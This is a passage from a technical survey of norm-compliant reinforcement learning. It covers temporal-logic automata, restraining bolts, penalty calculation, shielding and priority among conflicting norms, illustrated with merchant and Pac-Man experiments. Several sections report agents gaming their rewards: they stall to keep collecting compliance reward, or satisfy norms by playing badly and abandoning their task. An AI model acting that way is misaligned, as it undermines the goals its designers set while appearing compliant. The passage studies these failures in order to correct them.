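| Idle | Violated if "borrow" is true, otherwise idle | Idle | Pending if "borrow" is true, otherwise idle |
| Pending | Violated | Idle | Pending |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here are the prompt and late borrowers from earlier, with the memory state at the end of each day:

| Day | Prompt borrower | Memory state | Late borrower | Memory state |
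|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | borrow, dry | Pending | borrow, dry | Pending |
| 12 | dry | Pending | dry | Pending |
| 13 | back, dry | Idle | dry | Pending |
| 14 | back, dry, due | Idle | dry, due | Violated |
| 15 | back, dry | Idle | back, dry | Violated |

Some memory states are accepting, and a trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton ends in one of them. Here the only accepting state is "violated". If "idle" and "pending" are the accepting states instead, the same automaton represents the compliance specification.

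The memory states come from splitting the formula into a part about today and a part about the rest of the trace. "Until" splits like this:

¬back U due = due ∨ (¬back ∧ X(¬back U due))

Likewise, Fφ is the same as φ ∨ XFφ. Let V stand for the whole violation specification. On day 11, "borrow" is true and the other two propositions are false, so V ∨ (¬back U due) must hold from day 12. This remaining formula is the "pending" state. If the book comes back before it is due, the second half becomes false and only V is left, so the state is "idle". If the due date comes first, the second half becomes true and nothing remains to be satisfied, so the state is "violated".

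The number of different remainders is always finite, but in the worst case it is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A remainder is a logical combination of parts of the formula, and *n* parts can be true or false in 2ⁿ ways, which allows up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ combinations. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan pointed out that the size of the automaton depends on how many temporal operators the formula has and how deeply they are nested, and that the automata for most norms stay manageable. The return clause is an example of such a norm.

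### The product process

The product process pairs each environment state with the current memory state of every automaton, so it has |S| × |Q₁| × … × |Qₙ| states, where *S* is the set of environment states and *Qᵢ* is the set of memory states of automaton *i*. A library with 1,000 environment states and two norms of three memory states each gives 9,000 product states, and ten such norms give about 59 million. Many of these combinations never occur. For example, the return and keep-dry clauses have the same trigger, so one can't be idle while the other is pending.

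When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to *s′* with its usual probability. Each automaton moves according to the propositions true in *s* and, in the version that Neufeld and colleagues use, the action itself. The reward is

R′(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ, *s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + Σ *r*ᵢ

where the sum covers the formulas whose automata have just reached an accepting state, and *r*ᵢ is the reward attached to formula *i*. This reward depends on the whole history of the run, but only through the memory states, which are now part of the state. Ordinary Q-learning therefore works without modification. On day 16, the two borrowers are in different states of the product process, and the agent can learn to pay in one of them and not in the other. An optimal policy for the product process is also optimal for the original problem with history-dependent rewards.

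### What a reward without memory cannot express

Without the added memory, some tasks cannot be expressed as rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The only acceptable policies are always going north, always going east, always going south and always going west. But if always going north and always going east are both optimal, then both moves are optimal at every position, so a policy that zigzags between them is also optimal, even though the task forbids it.

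*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if a separate list of allowed actions for each state defines the set. A Markov reward therefore can't make the right action in one state depend on the action chosen in another.

Such tasks also turn up when Abel and colleagues draw sets of acceptable policies at random. They did this in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also found tasks that have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a problem for norms because people expect them to hold in every shop.

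*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) observes that these results assume the reward is Markov over the original states. An automaton that records the direction of the first move makes the grid task easy, since the reward can then penalize any move in another direction. But even with added memory, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because a finite decision process with discounted rewards always has an optimal policy without any randomness. A norm that inspectors must choose at random whom to search would need "draw lots" as an available action.

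Another way to gain expressive power is to keep several rewards separate instead of adding them up. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward with several components can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) lets designers write the automaton directly, without first writing a formula. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states, each with a reward function that applies while the machine is in that state. In the paper's example, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state, moves to a second when the agent gets the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode without a reward.

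A machine with a single memory state gives a Markov reward. With more states, it can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish. It can't count without limit, so it can't represent the norm that someone should buy a friend as many coffees as the friend has bought them, unless the number of coffees has a maximum.

The LTLf automata in the product process, with their rewards, form a reward machine. Seeing the machine's structure helps the agent learn faster, because it knows the rules for moving between memory states and can use one real step to work out what reward it would have received in each of the other states. For example, an agent that walks to the library desk as a punctual borrower can also learn what would have happened if it had been late.

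### Why learning needs a limit on time

An agent could try to learn a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying any LTL formula over infinite time. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that for most formulas no algorithm can guarantee success after a fixed amount of experience. The guarantee they consider, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), requires the learned policy to be within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

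Their counterexample can be retold with a robot that has to return a book through one of two unmarked hatches. One leads into the library and the other into a skip, from which the book can't be recovered. Both hatches usually jam, so each attempt gets the book through with a small probability *p* and otherwise leaves it in the robot's hands. The goal is F back. Always using the library hatch achieves this with probability 1, however small *p* is, and always using the skip hatch never does.

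During training, the robot can start again as often as it likes. But after *N* attempts, the probability that it has ever got a book through is only 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and until then it can only guess which hatch is right. Yang and colleagues show that the robot needs at least

*N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

samples. If δ is 0.1, this is 161 samples when *p* is 0.01 and 16,094 when *p* is 0.0001. The robot doesn't know *p*, so no number is large enough for every case.

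The formula G¬skip, "never put the book in the skip", has the same problem. An LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. Compliance specifications begin with G, so they are generally not learnable over infinite time. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on an environment like the one with the hatches, the number of samples they needed rose steeply as *p* fell.

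Switching to finite traces also requires a limit on their length, because a finite trace can still be arbitrarily long. Suppose the robot gets one attempt a day for 14 days and *p* is 0.0001. Even the right hatch then has a probability of only about 0.0014 of working over that period, so choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing. If *p* is large enough to matter within 14 days, the robot will soon see a book go through during training.

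Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 100 steps makes up less than 0.003 per cent of the largest possible total reward. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that an objective is learnable if, for every ε, the rest of the run can change the score by at most ε after some number of steps. Discounted reward machines meet this condition. But the guarantee covers only discounted reward, so a near-optimal policy can still break norms in the distant future.

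The guarantee also requires more samples as the time limit grows, as *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) notes for one such algorithm. Without a time limit, PAC guarantees require advance knowledge of the environment, such as its smallest transition probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee that, with probability 1, the learner eventually produces only optimal policies, though nobody can say in advance when this will happen.

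### The restraining bolt

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses automata to impose rules on an agent that already has its own goal. The name comes from a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. A restraining bolt is a list of LTLf formulas, each with a reward that the agent receives when its run so far satisfies the formula.

The bolt can use sensors that the agent lacks. For example, a robot waiter has information about where the drinks, snacks and guests are, while the bolt has information about each guest's identity, age and what they have received. The bolt's rule requires the robot to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The robot receives only the memory states and rewards from the bolt. In a simulation with two guests, it learned to follow the rule in about a minute. In the video game Breakout,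 the same bolt taught two different agents, one that could only move its paddle and one that could also shoot, to clear the columns of bricks from left to right.

De Giacomo and colleagues state that an agent can always learn an optimal policy from its own state and the memory states. Their proof seems to assume that the bolt's hidden information doesn't help predict what happens next, which isn't true in general. If the guests kept swapping seats, the robot's best action would depend on their ages, but its own state and the memory states might not show who was a minor. In the experiment the guests sat in known places, so the robot could learn which seat shouldn't get alcohol.

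The method doesn't guarantee compliance during or after training, as De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge, because a bolt may require something the agent can't do.

### Paying the agent to stall

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues found that restraining bolts can go wrong when the formulas are compliance specifications of conditional norms. Such a formula is true until something triggers the norm, so until then the automaton is in an accepting state and the agent collects the reward at every step. In their experiments, agents prolonged their runs to collect more reward and got stuck in cycles.

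Their worked example uses a small version of the merchant game. The merchant gets 50 for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. The norm forbids extracting wood from trees, and the merchant earns *r* for every step at which it counts as compliant. It starts in a dangerous area and can fight its way out, or keep making hopeless attempts to escape until the game ends after 15 steps with a penalty of 50. Three policies have the following values:

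| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Obey: take only ore to market | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + *r*(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Disobey: take ore and wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + *r*(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − *r*γ⁴ |
| Stall in the dangerous area | *r*(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ |

Obeying is better than disobeying only if *r*γ⁴ is greater than 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives *r* > 50 + 100γ⁶, so *r* must be greater than about 103.14 when γ is 0.9.

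For obeying to beat stalling, the income from trading must exceed what the merchant earns from the five extra steps:

*r* < (50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵) / (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴)

At γ = 0.9 this is 85.66 / 1.428, or 59.99. No reward is both above 103.14 and below 59.99, so the merchant will either cut wood or stall.

The exact numbers depend on the questionable assumption that a merchant who cuts wood loses *r* for only one step. A formula that begins with G stays false once broken, so with the plain automaton the merchant would lose *r* for every remaining step. The lower limit would then drop to 103.14 / (1 + γ + … + γ⁵), or about 22.01, and a reward of 40 would work. But if the merchant could stall forever, the upper limit would fall to about 21.6 and the conflict would return.

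De Giacomo and colleagues also allow a bolt to give its reward only at the end of an episode. This would remove the incentive to stall, because discounting makes a later reward worth less. But an agent that had already broken the norm would lose no further reward by breaking it again.

### Penalising violations instead

Neufeld and colleagues solve this with the normative restraining bolt, which uses violation specifications. The agent receives a negative reward when it breaks a norm and nothing when it complies. This resembles Anderson's reduction of obligation to sanctions, except that each norm has its own sanction. In the example above, the merchant now earns about 75 by obeying and loses about 10 by stalling, so any penalty above 103.14 works.

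Once the automaton for a violation reaches the state "violated", it stays there, so the agent would keep being penalized whatever it did and would have no reason to avoid a second violation. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. It returns to its initial state for punctual and achievement obligations. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force. A borrower would thus be penalized once for missing the due date, but once for every day on which the book was wet before its return.

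Resetting also erases the record of the breach, so a duty to pay a late fine needs an automaton of its own. If borrowers must pay the fine before the end of the month, the violation specification is

F(borrow ∧ (¬back U (due ∧ (¬pay U month-end))))

This is true if someone borrows a book, doesn't return it before the due date and then doesn't pay in time.

A permission is an exception that cancels a penalty. If doing α in situation β₁ incurs a penalty of *r*, and a permission allows α when β₂ is also true, the designer adds the formula F(α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂) with a reward of +*r*. The agent can't gain a net reward from this, because every act that earns the reward also incurs the penalty in the same step. For norms with deadlines, the two might not fully cancel, because the two automata might reach their accepting states at different times and discounting would then make the amounts unequal.

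Checking norms during training is also cheap, since the agent only looks up each automaton's next memory state in a table.

### The merchant under three sets of norms

In the full merchant game, the agent collects wood and ore on its way to market, and when bandits attack, it can fight, give up its goods or try in vain to escape. Without any norms, it learned to take the route with the most resources and to fight. Neufeld and colleagues then trained it for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms:

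| Norms | Penalties and rewards | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of danger, and if attacked there, unload the goods | −5 for being in danger, −120 for being attacked without unloading | It unloaded in the first dangerous area, which it had to cross, and avoided the second. |
| Don't extract wood, except when carrying none | −100 for extracting wood, +100 if carrying none | It extracted wood once. |
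| Reach the market before sundown | −50 for being late | It took a shorter and less profitable route. |

The first case is the contrary-to-duty problem that a single LTL formula could not handle. Separate penalties keep the two norms distinct. A merchant that enters a dangerous area and unloads receives a penalty of 5, while one that enters and fights receives 125. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the merchant would also have entered the second dangerous area without the reset, since it would have been penalized either way.

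Each penalty only has to outweigh what the merchant gains by breaking that norm. The penalty for failing to unload is 120, compared with 5 for entering danger, because unloading means losing all its goods, not because it is 24 times as important. Neufeld and colleagues chose these penalties by trial and error, though their 2025 paper gives computed minimums of 2.9 and 67.7 for the same two norms. If the goods became more valuable, the old penalties might no longer be enough. The merchant still weighs a punishment against a gain, like the shoplifter in Arnold and colleagues' shop, but its designers can at least tell which norm it broke.

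The merchant can also avoid a penalty by giving up on its task. In the 2025 experiments, when the only norm was to stay out of danger, it circled near its home until time ran out. For the contrary-to-duty case, the researchers had to make it keep moving towards the market. Circling complies with the norm, so it is more a sign of conflict between the norm and the task than a fault in the bolt.

These case studies show that the method can handle contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and deadlines, but they are weak evidence of how reliably it does so because they are single illustrative routes through one small game with hand-picked penalties.

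### Blocking actions instead of pricing them

Shielding is the main alternative to penalties. A shield removes forbidden actions before the agent can choose them, so the agent can't trade a violation for a large enough reward. If its information is correct and a safe action always exists, the shield also prevents violations during training, when an agent with a restraining bolt is still learning from its violations.

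A good shield also has to block actions that make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the library is a day's walk away and the book must be back by day 13. Staying at home on day 12 makes a violation certain, even though it doesn't break the norm that day. To block this choice, a shield needs a model of how long the walk takes, whereas an agent with a restraining bolt can learn this from experience. The normative supervisor described earlier removed only actions that broke a norm immediately, which is why the Pac-Man agent sometimes ended up with no compliant action left.

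Shields are least useful for contrary-to-duty obligations. The merchant has to cross a dangerous area to reach the market, so a strict shield would keep it at home. If it found itself in danger anyway, a shield for that prohibition alone could not rank unloading above fighting. The normative supervisor handles such cases by falling back on breaking as few rules as possible. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared this kind of filtering with penalties during training and concluded that each was effective but flawed, and that they worked best together. An agent trained with penalties learns to stay away from situations where every action breaks a norm, and the filter then stops it from breaking norms it could still obey.

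## Conflict and priority among several norms

The merchant in the trading game can't reach the market without crossing a dangerous area. If one norm requires it to arrive before sundown and another requires it to stay out of danger, it can't comply with both. Its designers have to decide which norm takes priority, and the agent has to act on that decision while uncertain of the outcomes of its actions.

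### When no policy can satisfy every norm

In deontic logic, two obligations conflict if nobody can fulfil both, and in the standard system such a pair makes everything obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, argue that every formal way of blocking this result weakens some principle that otherwise seems self-evident, such as "ought implies can". They instead look for the best an agent can do with the norms it has.

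Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, define conflict in terms of probability. Norms φ₁ to φₙ conflict if

max Pr(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) = 0

where the maximum covers all the agent's policies. An agent that only maximises its chance of full compliance then has no reason to prefer any policy, because they all have the same chance, zero.

This definition is too narrow in one way. Suppose customers must pay before they leave a shop but must leave immediately if the fire alarm sounds. The alarm rarely sounds, so a customer has a good chance of obeying both norms, and the definition doesn't count them as conflicting. But if the alarm sounds before the customer has paid, full compliance is impossible, and maximising its probability doesn't help the customer decide what to do.

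In another way, the definition is broader than the ordinary idea of conflict, because a single norm can meet it over infinite time. A robot that must always keep every room clean is certain to fail eventually if someone in the house keeps making messes. An agent is also certain to eventually break any "always" norm that it has a fixed chance, however small, of breaking at each step.

### Suspending a norm for a price

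Kasenberg and Scheutz let the agent ignore a norm for some steps and penalize it for each one. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, that norm's automaton updates as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current memory state, as if the step had not happened, and the agent receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

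The violation cost of a trace τ for a norm φ is the discounted minimum number of steps that the agent must ignore for the trace to satisfy the norm:

Viol(φ, τ) = min Σ γᵗ

Here the sum covers the ignored steps *t*, and the minimum covers every set of steps whose removal from τ leaves a trace that satisfies φ. With weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the total cost is

*w*₁ Viol(φ₁, τ) + … + *w*ₙ Viol(φₙ, τ)

The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected total. It plans in the product process using value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates each state's expected total from those of the states that can follow it. This requires knowing all the transition probabilities in advance. As the agent acts, it also reconsiders which past steps to count as suspended, because later events can change which choice gives the lowest total.

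When a single LTL formula contains both a prohibition and the duty to repair its violation, the prohibition makes the duty redundant. Giving each norm its own penalty avoids this. An overridden norm also still counts as broken, unlike a defeated duty in defeasible deontic logic.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms. Keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and preventing injury to humans 40,000. The discount factor was 0.99. Three of the scenarios involve a choice between norms:

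| Situation | Cost of leaving the mess | Cost of vacuuming | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps. | 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 | 200 | Wait |
| Broken glass would damage the robot and injure a person, who has a 12.5 per cent chance of coming in at each step. | At least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001 | 200 | Vacuum |
| The glass is the same, but the robot can warn the person, who has an 80 per cent chance of still being on the phone. | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96 | 200 | Warn the person and leave the glass |

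The choices are sensible, but the last one depends on the discount factor. The robot leaves the glass on the floor forever, and discounting caps the total penalty for this at 100. With a discount factor of 0.995, the cap would be 200 and warning the person would carry a total penalty of about 204, so the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. It seems wrong for a technical setting to decide which of these the robot does.

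### What the violation cost measures

Kasenberg and Scheutz's measure assumes that the badness of a violation depends mainly on how long it lasts. They call this assumption critical and concede that it is probably false of real moral norms. The measure itself doesn't always follow duration, as the library loan shows. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and let step 0 be day 11, when the borrower takes the book out.

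The careless borrower got the book wet on day 12. Ignoring that day leaves a trace that satisfies the keep-dry clause, at a cost of 0.9. Ignoring day 11 instead would also satisfy it, because nothing triggers the clause without "borrow", but this costs 1. The violation cost is therefore the lower of the two, 0.9.

If the book is wet on days 12 and 13, ignoring both days gives a total of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Ignoring day 11 instead gives a lower total of 1, so the violation cost is 1. It is also 1 if the book is wet for a month.

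The late borrower broke the return clause. The repair with the smallest penalty is to ignore day 14, the only day when "due" is true, which gives a penalty of 0.9³ = 0.729. The penalty is the same whether the borrower returns the book on day 15, a year later or never.

The penalty grows with the length of the violation for norms like "always keep the rooms clean", which have no trigger or deadline to ignore. A library that wants to charge for each late day could define a proposition "overdue" that is true on every late day and add the norm G¬overdue. The designer's wording therefore partly determines how severe a violation is.

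Even a penalty that grows with a violation's duration may not reflect how bad the violation is. Reading someone's diary for ten minutes isn't ten times as bad as reading it for one. The penalty also depends on how long each time step is. If the robot's designers halved the step length, a minute of dirt would cover twice as many steps and its penalty would nearly double, while the penalty for an injury that took a single step would stay the same.

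With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury 69 steps away has half the weight of one now. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether such discounting is valid, but the alternatives they consider also have problems. A fixed time limit leaves out everything after it, and temporary violations have no effect on an average cost per step over infinite time.

Their planner also becomes impractical as norms are added, because the numbers of states and actions both grow exponentially. With ten norms, the agent must consider 1,024 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" for every ordinary action.

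### Strict priority

When norms are weighted, many small violations can outweigh a large one. A strict, or lexicographic, priority order prevents this by having the agent compare policies on the most important norm first and consider the next norm only if there is a tie. Kasenberg and Scheutz left this option to future work.

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues built it into the normative restraining bolt, which gives an agent a penalty for each violation. In their *ordered* normative restraining bolt, the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm calculates the penalties:

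1. Each norm becomes a separate objective, with a reward of −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The agent's own task keeps its original reward.
2. Convex hull value iteration finds every policy that is best for at least one choice of positive penalties. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, but this version stores a set of lists, each containing a policy's value on every objective.
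3. From these policies, the algorithm picks the one that comes first in the priority order.
4. A linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints, finds the smallest penalties that make this policy the best.
5. The agent learns by ordinary Q-learning with those penalties.

Let *V*(π) be the value of a policy π for the agent's task, and *C*ᵢ(π) its expected discounted number of violations of norm *i*. With π\* for the chosen policy and *r*ᵢ for the penalties, the linear program minimises *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ subject to

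*V*(π\*) − Σ *r*ᵢ*C*ᵢ(π\*) ≥ *V*(π) − Σ *r*ᵢ*C*ᵢ(π) + ε

for every other policy π found in the second step. All the penalties must be positive, and ε is a small positive margin.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy respecting the priority order always exists, and that any policy optimal under the calculated penalties respects that order. If every state has an action that is best for all the norms at once, one policy minimises the discounted violations of every norm, so no ranking is needed.

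These guarantees concern discounted violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count slightly less than one violation now, so the "most compliant" policy may break a norm more often but later.

### Why the more important norm got the smaller penalty

Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant two norms. The more important one was to reach the market before sundown after leaving home, and the other was to stay out of danger. The algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 for missing sundown and 57.5 for entering danger. The merchant then behaved as intended, crossing the first dangerous area to reach the market in time and avoiding the second, although the path through it had more resources.

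It may seem odd that the more important norm has the smaller penalty. A simplified version with invented numbers and no discounting shows how this can happen:

| Policy | Income from trading | Misses sundown | Times in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Short route | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Long route | 100 | 0 | 2 |

The priority order favours the short route, which reaches the market in time with the fewest visits to danger. Let *r*₁ be the penalty for missing sundown and *r*₂ the penalty for danger. The short route beats the long one only if 40 − *r*₂ > 100 − 2*r*₂, so *r*₂ must be above 60. It beats staying near home only if 40 − *r*₂ > −*r*₁, so *r*₁ must be above *r*₂ − 40. The smallest penalties that make the short route best are therefore just over 20 for missing sundown and just over 60 for danger.

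The merchant already has a reason to go to the market because it earns income there, so the sundown penalty only has to make up the difference between that income and the danger penalty. The trading reward gives the merchant no reason to avoid danger, so the danger penalty alone has to outweigh the extra income from the long route. The real game has the same layout, which probably explains its penalties.

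Unlike the vacuum robot's weights, these penalties therefore don't measure importance. The balance between them is also easy to disrupt. If a cautious designer raised the danger penalty in the simplified version from 60 to 90 and left the other penalty at about 20, the merchant would stay home and break its most important norm.

For a small game with two norms, calculating the two penalties took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and used up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies to store is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. The calculation needs to run only once, before training, but it uses convex hull value iteration, which requires a model of the environment, as does the planner of Kasenberg and Scheutz; only the later Q-learning works without a model.

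Keeping a separate Q-function for each norm makes it possible to switch norms on and off. In another test, the merchant was prohibited from extracting wood, but after 15 steps a permission came into force for merchants carrying no wood. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second, and obeyed the prohibition from then on. It isn't clear how far this extends, because a Q-function predicts what will happen if the agent keeps following its learned policy, and changing the norms may change that policy.

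### Ordered values

Neufeld and colleagues adapted their algorithm from work on moral values. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any strict order of objectives in a finite decision process, some set of positive weights makes the agent respect that order.

In their example, a car must reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. The values, from most to least important, are safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own task). The algorithm found 14 candidate policies and gave safety a weight of 0.55, comfort 0.75 and achievement 1, so here too the most important value has the smallest weight. With these weights, the car learned to reach its destination while avoiding both pedestrians and bumps, and its reward for the task fell from 10 to 6.

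These weights need not be the smallest possible, because the linear program in this version minimises the total weighted reward of the chosen policy. The car's chosen policy has no violations, so its total is 6 whatever the safety and comfort weights are. Neufeld and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the sum of the penalties instead.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also measured how running time grew with the number of objectives. On an artificial grid with seven positions in each dimension and one objective per dimension, the average time rose from 49 seconds with five objectives to 696 seconds with six and 17,272 seconds (about 4.8 hours) with seven. Finding the candidate policies took almost all of this time.

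*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) develops the same approach and shows that the car behaves differently when the order of the values changes. Achievement is one of the ranked values, so a designer can place it above comfort, whereas Neufeld and colleagues always put the agent's task last. The more flexible ranking seems better for everyday norms, since few people would abandon a journey to avoid a bump.

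### The car that never leaves the garage

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) argues against strict priority with the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. If the car has no chance of a collision in its garage and a tiny chance on the road, a strict order keeps it in the garage. Lower norms and the task matter only when policies tie on the highest norm, so even the smallest difference in collision risk decides the choice.

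Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' car avoided this problem because it had a route on which it never hit anyone. If every route had carried a one-in-a-billion risk of hitting someone and parking had carried none, their theorem would have guaranteed that some weights would keep the car parked.

Neufeld and colleagues soften the order with a score for judging a policy's behaviour:

ζ = E[*G* / *G*max] + Σ *b*ᵏ⁽ⁱ⁾ · E[(*M*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ) / *M*ᵢ]

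*G* is the reward for the agent's task and *G*max the highest possible reward. For norm *i*, *v*ᵢ is the number of violations and *M*ᵢ the highest possible number. The rank *k*(*i*) is higher for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. If *b* is large enough, the score reproduces the strict order, but as *b* approaches 1, the norms and the task count almost equally.

*Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli, 2024) also combines ranked objectives into a single cost, but its algorithms approach the strict order in the limit. Neufeld and colleagues deliberately stay well short of the strict order, with *b* = 10.

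Under this score, *b* determines how high the risk of a collision can be before the car stays parked. Suppose that a completed trip earns the full task reward, a parked car earns nothing, and a trip involves at most one collision, with probability *p*. If avoiding collisions has rank 1, driving scores 1 + *b*(1 − *p*) and parking scores *b*. Driving is better whenever *p* is below 1/*b*, so at *b* = 10 the car would drive even if almost one trip in ten ended in a collision. To limit the risk to one in a million, *b* would have to be a million. The softened order lets the car drive, but someone still has to choose *b* by deciding how much risk is acceptable for a trip.

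### Six sets of norms in Pac-Man

The same work extends restraining bolts to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. Pac-Man gets 10 points for each of 55 food pellets and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses one point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. For a while after eating either of two power pellets, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each.

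Neufeld and colleagues combined four norms into six norm bases:

- **Vegan:** Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- **Blue permission:** Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost. Together with the vegan norm, this makes the "vegetarian" base.
- **Hungry:** Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- **Penalty:** Pac-Man must stop for one turn after eating a ghost.

The hungry norm conflicts with the vegan norm and ranks above it, so Pac-Man does best by eating exactly one ghost. Adding the blue permission removes the conflict by allowing Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost.

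The network receives 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, and one extra input for each memory state of each automaton. That input is 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. Ten automata with three memory states each therefore add only 30 inputs.

Convex hull value iteration would be infeasible for this game, so Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties by trial. For each norm base, they tried 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five policies with each set, and kept the set with the highest ζ. The search needs no model of the environment, but it takes a lot of computation. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one core, so a full search for one norm base with training runs of that length takes roughly 2,500 core-hours.

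They used two learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Each row below averages 20 newly trained policies, with 10,000 games each:

| Norms | Algorithm | Games that broke "hungry" | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | – | – | 84% | 1,490 |
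| None | PPO | – | – | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 12.1% | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 5.6% | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.093 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.032 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | DQN | 17.3% | 0.206 | 89% | 1,223 |
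| Hungry, vegetarian | PPO | 4.8% | 0.400 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry, penalty, vegan | DQN | 11.9% | 0.860 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, penalty, vegan | PPO | 3.3% | 1.099 | 90% | 1,030 |

Without norms, Pac-Man ate about 3.7 ghosts per game, so the vegan norm changed its behaviour almost completely. The drop in score is less serious than it looks, because 800 of the maximum 1,795 points come from eating ghosts, and a vegan Pac-Man can't score above 995.

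PPO handled the conflict between "hungry" and "vegan" well. It ate slightly more than one ghost per game on average, and more than one in only 5.6 per cent of games. DQN failed, breaking the hungry norm in 40.6 per cent of games and eating a ghost in at most 9.3 per cent. In at least half of its games, therefore, it complied with both norms by playing badly, neither eating a ghost nor reaching 100 points. The merchant that circled near its home similarly complied with its norms by performing badly.

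The comparison is a little unfair to DQN because the search chose these penalties using PPO. But DQN also did much worse than PPO on this norm base in earlier trials with hand-picked penalties, so the penalties probably don't explain the whole difference.

DQN was better at using the permission. Under the vegetarian norms, it ate the blue ghost 1.9 times per game, compared with 0.7 for PPO, which probably had trouble telling the ghosts apart. PPO broke no norm by leaving the blue ghost alone, but it scored about 250 points less. Both algorithms learned the contrary-to-duty norm. DQN always stopped after eating a ghost, and PPO almost always did.

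The search also showed that a higher penalty can do harm, as in the simplified merchant example. When the vegan penalty was too high, Pac-Man broke the more important hungry norm more often. Varying *b* for the hungry and vegetarian norms supported a softened order, because larger values of *b* only marginally improved compliance with the hungry norm and led to many more violations of the vegetarian one.

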